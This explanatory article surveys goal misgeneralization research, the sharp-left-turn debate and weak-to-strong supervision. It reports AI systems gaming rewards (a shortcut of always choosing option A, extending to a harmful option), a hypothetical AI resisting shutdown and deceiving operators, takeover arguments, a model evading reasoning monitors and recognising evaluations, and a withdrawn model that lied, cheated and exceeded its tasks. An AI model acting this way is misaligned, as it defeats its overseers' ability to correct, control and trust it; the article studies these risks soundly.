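# Why the way AI models generalize matters for alignment: the arguments of Soares, Sutskever and other safety researchers

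## How a system can keep its skills and pursue the wrong goal

Developers train modern AI systems rather than programming their behaviour line by line. They show a neural network examples, or let it act, then score the result and adjust the network's internal numbers to make better scores more likely. Generalization is how well behaviour learned this way carries over to cases that were not in training. Such cases always turn up because the situations a system meets in use differ from those in training, a difference researchers call distribution shift. Many behaviours usually fit the training data equally well, and which one the system learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to settle on one solution among several. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, depends on generalization because developers can check a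 system's behaviour only in the situations they thought to test.

Discussions of the subject often confuse two gaps. The first is the human–AI generalization gap, which means that people learn from fewer examples than models do and transfer what they learn more reliably. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suspects that this gap may be what makes alignment hard. The second gap is between a single system's skills and its goals. After a distribution shift, the system's skills may still work (capability generalization) while it no longer pursues what its developers intended (a failure of alignment generalization). Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects this to happen in very capable systems. Either gap can exist without the other, since a model could learn as quickly as a child and still pursue the wrong goal, or need a million examples and still pursue the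 right one.

By late 2026 the gap between people and AI had narrowed sharply on tests. ARC-AGI-3 drops a player into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. People can solve all of them, and when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, but Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it did so only with a special test setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, a result Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Models did less well on office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested six models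 on the group's own tasks, and none met its standard for employees on any of them.

### Two definitions

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the gap between skills and goals with a toy case. An assistant learns Alice's taste in flights from two of her past choices. Both times she took the only non-stop flight, which happened to be a night flight. Her real preferences put a weight of −1 on cost, −5 on each stop and −3 on flying at night. But weights of +1, −5 and +2 explain both choices just as well, because her dislike of stops was enough to settle them. An assistant that learns those weights will book her expensive night flights. It will have learned the wrong goal from correct feedback, because the feedback fit more than one goal.

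When a system keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal, the failure is called goal misgeneralization. It differs from reward misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong thing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also makes this distinction. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) points out that a system with a misspecified reward misbehaves while scoring well on that reward, whereas a system that has misgeneralized scores badly on the reward it was trained on because it now pursues a different goal.

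Langosco and colleagues work in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an environment and training strengthens whatever earned reward. Their definition has two parts. The agent's reward in the new environment must be low, and a goal must explain its behaviour better than an unoptimized policy does, meaning a fixed rule for acting, which they call a device. To compare the explanations they take a path τ through the environment and work out its probability twice:

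A(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible goals R

D(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible devices d

Here η is the prior, the weight given to each goal or device before the path is observed. If A(τ) exceeds D(τ) on average, the agent counts as goal-directed. This test worked as hoped in a small gridworld. It gave a policy that went to the goal's former location a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, and a policy that got stuck after its starting point changed a probability of 0.07. The paper acknowledges that in anything larger, the sums become intractable and nobody knows a good prior over goals. It also never formally defines how low a "low" reward must be, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes.

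Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without using probabilities. They count a model as capable of a task in a given setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief further training, gets it to do the task well there. They count its behaviour as consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but does some other task well instead.

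Shah's definition covers any learning system, not just reinforcement learners. More importantly, it also requires that the model be able to do what its developers wanted. For example, a warehouse robot that has learned to fetch red boxes might deliver brown ones under new lamps because its camera can't tell red from brown. Langosco's definition would count this as goal misgeneralization, since the robot acts purposefully but earns little reward. Shah's definition would count it only if light tuning could fix the error, because otherwise the robot has lost a skill. Anyone who wants to argue that skills outlast goals needs the stricter definition. Without it, some of the evidence will be cases where the model lost a skill.

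Both definitions rest on behaviour. Neither requires that the system represent a goal internally, or want anything.

### Coins, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues took most of their demonstrations from Procgen, a suite of simple video games that generates new levels so that agents cannot memorize them. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. Going right had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin, which made it a proxy goal. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to get it.

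The researchers also tried to find out which proxy the agent had learned. Its network has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates rose near the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it every time it got there (n = 114), even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. So the actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned about coins. Because the two parts learned different things, it is a simplification to speak of "the goal" of even this small network.

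Correcting the goal sometimes took more variety in training. In a maze game, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and agents learned to head for the corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position in training within a region around the corner, agents still relied on the location until that region was quite large.

In another maze experiment, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not learn to head for a fixed position. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it took the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding runs where the red line was in the way). Nothing in training favoured colour over shape, so the preference for colour came from the agent's inductive bias. Whether this is a failure depends on what the designer intended, since an agent meant to seek yellow things would have generalized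 well.

In the keys and chests game, an agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and it earns reward only for opening a chest. Collecting keys was never a perfect proxy for this goal, but training levels held twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited how many chests the agent could open. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the round trying to collect the keys shown in its inventory display.

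From these cases, Langosco and colleagues draw two conditions that they call necessary for this kind of failure. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, since an agent that has memorized a sequence of moves will fail when its environment changes. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. Almost any real task meets both conditions, so inductive bias determines whether the agent learns the proxy or the goal. They expect it to favour the proxy fairly often. A proxy can depend on simpler features, or on features the network learns easily. It can also be denser, meaning that the agent encounters it more often and has more to learn from, which they suspect happened with the keys. They compare this to evolution, which selected for descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

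### The agent that followed, and the model that asked

Researchers built those games to produce the failure, but Shah and colleagues also looked for cases that nobody had arranged. The clearest is an agent that another team had trained in a 3D world of obstacles and coloured spheres. The agent has to visit the spheres in an order it does not know, and it gains reward for a correct visit and loses reward for a wrong one. In training, a partner bot often walks the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it and remember the route for when the bot disappears.

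The researchers changed the setting in two ways. First they flipped the agent's view vertically. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which was a loss of capability. Then they restored the view and replaced the expert bot with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skillfully avoided the obstacles but followed the anti-expert from penalty to penalty, even though it could observe its own reward at every step. It scored far worse than it would have by standing still or moving at random, which usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1 in this world.

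That contrast is the best reason to treat goal misgeneralization as a safety problem in its own right. But the example has weaknesses. The reward never favoured following, but training included a side task of predicting the partner's position, which may well have drawn the network's attention to the partner. Shah's definition also requires that the agent was able to do the intended task. Shah and colleagues argue that noticing the error was "straightforward in principle", given the visible penalties, but a short tuning run that recovered the right behaviour would have been better evidence.

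A system's own success can also cause the distribution shift. In one of Shah's gridworlds, an agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step rounds almost always had monsters around and learned to value shields. In 200-step rounds, it destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step rounds, which were long enough for them to see a world without monsters, behaved properly.

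The hardest case to classify involves Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues gave it ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknowns, and in each the model asked the user for both values before answering. Gopher then asked the right number of questions when an expression had one unknown or three. When there were none, it still asked a question, although the prompt had told it to provide the value once it knew all the variables. Told to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6" it gave the correct answer, 8.

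"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals" interprets Gopher's unnecessary question as the result of a misgeneralized goal, to question the user at least once before answering. The behaviour meets the paper's definition, because the model can do the sum, does not do it straight away, and reliably performs some other task. It is also somewhat flexible, since a model that was merely copying would have asked two questions every time. But a habit of format explains the result just as well, because all ten examples opened with a question, as did the reply. The agent in CoinRun jumped over obstacles to reach the end of the level, whereas Gopher faced no obstacle to asking its question, so the experiment could not show whether it would overcome one to ask. Langosco's comparison of agents and devices might well favour the device here, because "start with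 a question" is a very short rule. On balance, the case is good evidence that correct examples can leave a language model's behaviour underdetermined, but it is poor evidence about the kind of goal that worries Soares, which a model uses its skills to pursue.

### What later work found

These results come from small game-playing networks and a language model that is now several generations old. Shah and colleagues said they had designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples are weak evidence of how often such failures happen unprompted. Researchers have since studied how to prevent, predict and detect the problem, and whether it appears in language models during training.

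The small amount of variety that helped in Langosco's experiment, 2%, will not always be enough in other environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why. It calls a level distinguishing if pursuing the proxy there can mean doing badly on the true goal. Suppose that such levels make up a share α of training, and that the return on any level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that ignores the true goal only where it conflicts with the proxy then loses at most α on average. In practice, training stops within some distance ε of the best possible score. If α is no larger than ε, this agent scores well enough that the training score cannot rule it out. In two of the paper's three gridworlds, standard training misgeneralized until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this.

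Their remedy is to train the agent to minimize the worst regret that an adversary can cause by choosing the levels, rather than to maximize average return on a fixed mix of levels. An agent's regret on a level is the best achievable return minus the agent's own. If the agent always runs to the corner, the adversary keeps putting the cheese elsewhere. A perfect agent has zero regret on every level, so an agent within ε of the minimax optimum has regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including whatever it meets after training.

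Current methods only approximate this. In the maze with cheese in the corner and 1% distinguishing levels, every version tested generalized correctly, while standard training did not. In keys and chests, one version did worse than standard training because its estimates of the return available in a level were inaccurate. The proof also assumes that the adversary can construct the distinguishing levels and that the reward in them is reliable. These assumptions are reasonable for a maze, but for a system deployed in the world, the situations that matter most may be impossible to simulate or score.

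Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict what an agent will pursue from its training history. They trained maze agents to reach an object of a given shape and colour, many of them in two stages with different targets, and then offered each agent pairs of objects. A single score per object, fitted on some of the pairs, correctly predicted the agent's preference in about 90% of the held-out pairs. Values learned in the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features that the second stage did not reward. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each stage changes only the values an agent places on the current target's features and on features the network treats as similar, and the change stops once the target's value is high enough. The values that earlier training gave to other features therefore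 remain.

In these mazes, shape counted for more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the gem. The 89% figure was probably specific to that gem, that line and that network, and doesn't establish a general preference for colour. Brown and Young's results may not generalize either, because they come from one type of network and one training run per agent. But Brown and Young also found that such preferences follow rules that a simple model can capture.

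Researchers have made less progress on detecting wrong goals. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study of an agent trained in a gridworld where the goal is always in the top right corner. The agent's policy is a decision tree, a set of branching rules that a person can read. Reading the rules could reveal that the agent is heading for the corner rather than the goal, but nobody can read a large language model this way. A common substitute is a process reward model, which scores each step of a model's reasoning, but each step may look sensible even when the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for process reward models comes mainly from mathematics, where each step can be checked on its own, and does not show that they catch an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

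In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues deliberately built this failure into a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. They taught it to answer sometimes as "Alice", who answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and sometimes as "Bob", who does the opposite. The questions under the two labels are identical. Reinforcement learning on label A alone raised accuracy there from 40% to 63% and cut accuracy on label B from 40% to zero. Training had selected Alice, who refuses questions labelled B, without removing any of the model's knowledge. In a variant with labels for years, training on tasks from 2025 improved performance on those tasks but left it poor on tasks from 2026 and 2027, so regular retraining would always have lagged behind the newest tasks. The researchers stress that the setup is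 artificial, and it proves only that such a failure can happen.

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) report an experiment closer to CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They trained language models on multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and scored 31%, compared with 82% when it was trained on shuffled options. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly resisted the shortcut, so size seems to help within that family, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen did much better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

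"Choose A" looks as much like a habit as "What's 6?" does, but here the written reasoning shows that the skill survived. Some models worked out the right number and then picked A anyway. A judge model counted this in about 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, and a mechanical check of the numbers counted it in 19%. The two measures differ widely, but both are far above the level after training on shuffled options (6% and zero). The habit also carried over to a choice between a harmful option and honest work. The most susceptible model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, picked the harmful option in 84% of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B. This was a single prompt, and the result shows only a preference for a position, but that preference was enough to make the model choose the harmful option.

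Mishra and colleagues then tried to undo the damage with 200 more training steps on shuffled options. Some models returned almost to normal on the maths problems. But on 50 general-knowledge questions, which neither round of training had included, two of the Llama 3.2-3B runs still chose A 76% and 72% of the time.

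## The argument that capabilities generalize further than alignment

Soares claims more than the experiments with games and small language models show. He expects that, by default, a sufficiently capable AI's skills will start to work far outside its training while its alignment does not. He calls this point the sharp left turn.

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) describes OpenMind, a fictional company that trains AI systems in many video games and simulations. The systems learn to pursue objectives that the operators describe in English. They also learn to let certain characters remove them from a game, which is meant to teach them to accept shutdown, and not to strip-mine in Minecraft, which is meant to teach them to limit side effects. They answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, and OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system's skills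 begin to generalize well beyond its training. The system still applies what it learned about not talking itself into believing that bad situations are unlikely, but it now wants to avoid shutdown and will deceive the operators if that helps.

The argument depends on four premises. The first is that some AI will become skilled in areas far outside its training. The second is that many kinds of training teach the same ways of reasoning well, so capable systems end up with similar skills. The third is that nothing comparable pushes their goals towards the ones developers want. The fourth is that a capable system has its own reasons to drop the restraints it learned in training.

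### Skills far beyond training

Soares expects some team to build an AI that masters fields such as physics and bioengineering well enough to threaten the world, probably without being trained for its most skilled feats. He cites human history as evidence, since people landed on the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Human machines now fly faster and higher than any animal and carry more, which Soares sees as a sharp change from the trend evolution had followed until then.

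Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the sudden acceleration in human capabilities to culture, which let humans keep some of what earlier generations had learned. In other animals, almost everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. Pope estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. Pope argues that AI developers have no similar speedup available, because they already put their computing power into training one large model rather than millions of short-lived ones.

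Pope accepts that AI progress could still accelerate rapidly, either through AI doing AI research or through AI seeking out its own training data. He expects both routes to be less abrupt than the acceleration in human capabilities and to leave time for experiments.

This is a good reason to doubt a sudden jump, but the threat does not require one. The threat is that an AI's skills generalize to many domains, alignment techniques that used to work stop working, and people fail to intervene. The danger would be greater if skills improved overnight or in every domain at once, but people could also watch the change happen over years and still not find a fix in time.

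In a follow-up to his post, Soares draws a different lesson from culture. Much of what people can do is stored in their textbooks rather than their genes, so he expects an AI to gain many of its skills outside its training too. Developers correct a model through training, so skills it gained another way would develop without that correction. Pope agrees with Soares about what happened to humans, but doubts that an AI could get far this way without gathering new data from each new domain.

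### Why nothing corrects the goal

Soares compares good thinking to a well that systems slide into from many directions. Whether an AI trains on games, code or physics, accurate beliefs and workable plans help it score better, and the same methods produce them in every domain. But the goal the system optimizes for is what he calls a free parameter, because good planning serves any goal equally well.

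Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already explained in *AGI Ruin* (2022) why training would correct false beliefs but not wrong goals. Reality "hits back" at a false belief because the belief leads to a wrong prediction, which raises the model's error score, and the next adjustment corrects the belief. A wrong goal doesn't raise the error score if it leads to the same behaviour as the right goal in every training case, as happened in CoinRun.

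One reply is that feedback does carry information about goals. Soares imagines a colleague arguing that if developers can judge outcomes well, every correction makes the system slightly more capable and slightly better aimed at what they want. He answers that this assumes all of the system's gains come from training. His answer concedes a significant point, because while an AI learns only from feedback that its developers control, the feedback will correct any error that shows up in a case they score. The AI's goal is then not entirely unconstrained. The premise that it is unconstrained is much stronger for an AI that learns by itself.

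Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that the opposite is likely. He treats alignment largely as the ability to judge outcomes, which he argues is easier than achieving them. Developers often score a model's answers with a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer and can be as small as a single layer on top of the main network. When unsure, a judge can assume the worst and lose little, but an agent has to explore. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Adults seldom mistake a bad situation for a good one, though they often fail to bring about what they want, and young children know what they want long before they can get it.

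These are good reasons to expect that an AI will understand what people value, as OpenMind's system did. But Soares's premise is about what drives the system's actions, and Millidge is less confident about that. He writes that he does not fully understand how to instil values in the part of an agent that acts without planning. He also warns that a model trained directly against a reward model may find answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly, especially if the trained model is much more powerful. Soares expects rapid gains in skill to produce that kind of gap in power.

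Soares said in advance that good answers to moral questions would not count against him, because understanding values is different from acting on them. Chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that doesn't mean that chimpanzees, if made much more intelligent, would be more willing than squirrels to give up hunger and eat purely for the sake of their genes. Soares expects AI systems to improve on various measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, creating a false sense of security. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026) agrees that confusion about what supervisors want is not the main obstacle.

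### Genetic fitness and contraception

Soares's central analogy is again evolution, this time as evidence about goals. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes. Those ancestors could not reason about genetic fitness, so they evolved hunger and sexual desire instead. People now can reason about it, and they could in principle eat and have children with fitness in mind. Instead they invented contraception, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of food. Becoming far more intelligent did not make people adopt the objective they had been selected for.

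Pope denies that humans are an example of a system that trained in one environment and then misbehaved in another. A human brain keeps learning from its own rewards throughout life, so an ancient hunter and a modern city-dweller are the products of two separate training runs, and it is no surprise that they turned out differently. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote about these arguments in 2025 shortly before joining Anthropic, adds that evolution could not have aimed people at genetic fitness, because nobody had the concept until recently. Language models, by contrast, learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human writing early in training, which makes later training more likely to build their motivations around those concepts.

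Together these objections make evolution poor evidence of how often AI systems will acquire the wrong goal. The failure itself is still real, because the agents that ran past the coin did train in one environment and fail in another. The evolution analogy was supposed to add a reason to expect this failure by default in very capable systems, but after Pope's criticism it adds little.

Pope also disputes the claim that alignment techniques will stop working when capabilities jump. He lists eight such techniques, including training on human feedback, and eleven recent capability advances, such as better rules for matching a model's size to the amount of training data. He expects none of the advances to interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques, and thinks ordinary engineering can handle less serious problems. The exception is techniques that depend on a model's internal structure,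 which may need rebuilding for each new design.

This was a forecast, though Pope suggested testing it by picking pairs at random. The choice of technique also matters. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports on one that did not carry over even to more realistic tests of the same model. More importantly, all eleven advances were changes that people made to how they build and train models. Pope himself considers it riskier for AIs to keep refining their own training data, because odd feedback loops could lead them away from human values.

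### Learning with and without supervision

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomously an AI learns. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, because they produce ideas, discard the incoherent ones, and build on the rest. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, could do something similar because it could test its moves in a perfect simulator of the game. Proof-checking software can provide this kind of feedback in mathematics. No equivalent tool exists for law, military strategy or running a business, yet people make progress in these fields by relying on their own sense of what is plausible.

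An AI that could do the same would keep inventing new options and new ways of seeing its situation, so it would repeatedly create its own distribution shift. Its skills would survive each shift because it could still use experiments and checks for consistency to tell true ideas from false ones. Byrnes sees no equivalent way for it to tell good aims from bad ones.

Byrnes finds the optimists' case much stronger where people check the AI's work at every step. People have preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes could not make a super-plague, but he knows he is against making one. An AI that has learned such preferences has guidance about actions well beyond its current abilities, and it can ask when it is unsure.

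Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a bad model of AI training, and instead imagines Ev, a designer of humans. Ev gives them drives that suit Africa 100,000 years ago, such as a taste for sugar, and checks that they behave sensibly there. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Ev is a closer comparison than natural selection because she resembles a programmer who chooses a reward function and then leaves the system to learn. The comparison is still too pessimistic in one respect, because Ev stayed away the whole time, while AI developers can watch and intervene. Byrnes acknowledges that this makes a big difference, but he expects people eventually to build AIs that make discoveries entirely on their own, and he leans towards pessimism about whether good motivations would last in them.

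On his account, the more a system learns without human correction, the less reassuring its past good behaviour is, though this does not settle who is right.

### Whether restraints would hold

The premise about restraints rests on the observation that a system can rarely achieve its goal if someone switches it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. Training can instil a habit of accepting shutdown, but Soares expects this reason to outweigh the habit as the system gets better at planning.

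A commenter on Soares's post questioned whether skill and the consistent pursuit of goals must develop together. An AI might become a superhuman scientist long before it pursues any goal coherently enough to resist shutdown. As an analogy, the commenter noted that matter and energy are the same thing at a deep level, yet mastering huge amounts of energy has not enabled anyone to make large amounts of matter. If AIs become very capable long before they pursue goals consistently, people could use them to work on alignment in the meantime.

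Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Carlsmith presents it, they argue that training leaves an AI with many strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour. With so many drives, at least one is likely to be open-ended, meaning that more matter and energy would always satisfy it a little better. A sufficiently powerful AI would therefore have a reason to take control of the world, and would use it for ends that people find worthless. Compared with the 2022 post, the book relies less on the moment when an AI's skills increase sharply and more on how precisely developers would have to get its motives right.

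Carlsmith accepts that the drives may be strange, and that if a powerful AI optimized the whole future for slightly wrong values, little of worth would remain. But he thinks developers should pursue the less demanding goal of an AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power. He compares this to an image classifier, whose concept of a cat differs from a person's but which can still label unfamiliar photographs reliably. The difference would matter far more if someone asked for the most cat-like image possible. Similarly, an AI might care about "schmonesty", a concept slightly unlike honesty, and still behave honestly in every situation where it matters. He also argues that one open-ended drive isn't enough for a takeover, because it would have to outweigh the AI's aversion to breaking rules and its fear of failing, and developers can also limit the AI's opportunities.

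His main criticism of the book is that it argues at length that an AI's motives will not generalize perfectly, then treats imperfect generalization as if it meant catastrophe. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to the 2022 post. It is much easier to show that a drive will fail in some situation than to show that it will fail in one where the AI could do irreparable harm.

The comparison with cats is weak in one respect, because photographs are not usually designed to fool a classifier, whereas an AI with a long-term goal has a reason to search for ways around its own restraints. If it will not lie, it may find a plan that works without lying. Carlsmith calls this problem the nearest unblocked neighbor and has no complete solution to it. He also sets aside the case of an AI that behaves well in tests to mislead its developers. He is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, and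 he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power.

### The record since 2022

When Soares wrote his post, an AI that could threaten well-defended computer systems was hypothetical. In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the rating means that a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement also reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The premise that capabilities will generalize very far looks much more plausible than it did in 2022. It is harder to say how far these results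 go beyond what the model learned in training, since developers train such models heavily on mathematics and code.

This jump in skill came with better behaviour. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Pope forecast roughly this result, but Soares had also said that measures of alignment would improve before the turn, so it does not refute him. The number of flags also depends on how much misbehaviour the monitoring catches. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model has more control over what appears in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures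 does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, and that it was expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help. On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

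Soares's side can fairly cite this as evidence against the assumption that good behaviour carries over from one model to a more capable successor, but not as an example of a sharp left turn. *Sharp Left Turn*, a review of Soares's post, stresses that the idea concerns a specific mechanism by which growing skills break alignment, not just the observation that skills have generalized better. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults could have come from that mechanism, or from training that rewarded finished tasks too generously, which would be reward misspecification. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also describes how the company tightened its alignment thresholds after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, so failing the new test does not prove that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than models from before the change.

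The optimists can point out that people did intervene in this case, since OpenAI found the problem before release and acted on it. But this does not show that tests will catch a model that hides its intentions. OpenAI's system card advises reading GPT-6 Astra's results alongside the evidence that the model can tell when it is being evaluated.

More cases of this kind may not settle the dispute. Soares wrote that he could change his mind if he gained a technical understanding of intelligence, or if he saw AIs pass certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn. But he did not name the thresholds, and only hoped to recognise them when he saw them. He admitted that this was inconvenient, since his doubters may remain unconvinced until it is too late. Carlsmith argues that anyone who learns from an AI's misbehaviour outside training should also learn from its good behaviour there.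 By that rule, GPT-6 Astra is evidence for the optimists and GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against them, though neither is much evidence about an AI that does most of its learning alone.

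## Whether a strong model can learn what a weak supervisor means

Byrnes found the optimists' case strongest where people check an AI's work at every step, but people can check only work they understand. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, its users may be unable to tell whether the code follows their instructions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model's answers about it are honest. They can still give feedback, but some of it will be wrong. The model would then have to generalize from that feedback to what they meant, and it could instead learn to produce whatever they would approve of.

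Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a way to study this problem before superhuman models exist. A small language model stands in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman model, and the large one is trained on the small one's labels. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs if the large model ends up performing better than the small one. The researchers had some reason to expect this, because a model that can write complicated code can probably also judge, to some degree, whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor would then only need to draw out an ability the model already has.

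The researchers belonged to OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Sutskever largely disappeared from view after the OpenAI board fired and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI folded the team into its other research, as Fortune (2024) reported. Fortune also reported that OpenAI never gave the team the 20% of its computing power that it had promised, and that Burns and two of his co-authors had left by August.

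### Measuring what the student recovers

The method has three steps. First, the researchers train a small model on half of a dataset with correct labels. This is the weak supervisor, and it then labels the other half, making mistakes. Second, they train a large model, the student, on those labels without showing it the correct ones. Third, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling for what the student could have achieved. They then compare the three models' scores on new examples:

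PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

PGR stands for performance gap recovered. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, so the student has recovered half the gap. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it matched the ceiling model despite learning from flawed labels.

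Because PGR is a ratio, a student that scores 89% also has a PGR of 0.5 if its supervisor scores 88% and the ceiling is 90%. Calculating PGR requires correct labels, which nobody will have for work that people cannot check. Researchers can therefore use PGR to compare methods in a test, but not to find out whether a method has worked on a superhuman model.

### Language, chess and human preferences

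Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. On 22 language datasets covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and science, students almost always beat their supervisors. When a supervisor at the level of the much older GPT-2 labelled data for GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the gap. The share recovered also rose with the size of the student, which is encouraging if people will have to supervise ever larger models.

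In chess puzzles, where the models had to find the best first move, PGR fell as students grew. It was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and rose above 40% only when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. Training on the weak labels made some students worse than the same model without any training on puzzles.

Training in smaller steps, called bootstrapping, improved results on the puzzles. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. With this method, accuracy kept rising as the student got larger. Some alignment plans rely on the same idea, with each generation of AI helping to supervise the next. But in early tests bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks, and not at all on reward modelling.

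Reward modelling is the task closest to alignment practice, since developers use reward models to train assistants such as ChatGPT. Students predicted which of two replies a person preferred. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller. First training the models on the conversations and replies, without the preferences, raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues concluded that today's training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

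### Letting the student disagree

A student that had learned a task perfectly would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. The students often agreed noticeably more than that, so they were copying some of the supervisor's errors. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy tended to rise early in training and then fall as it learned the errors too. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the performance gap recovered (PGR), but finding that moment requires correct labels.

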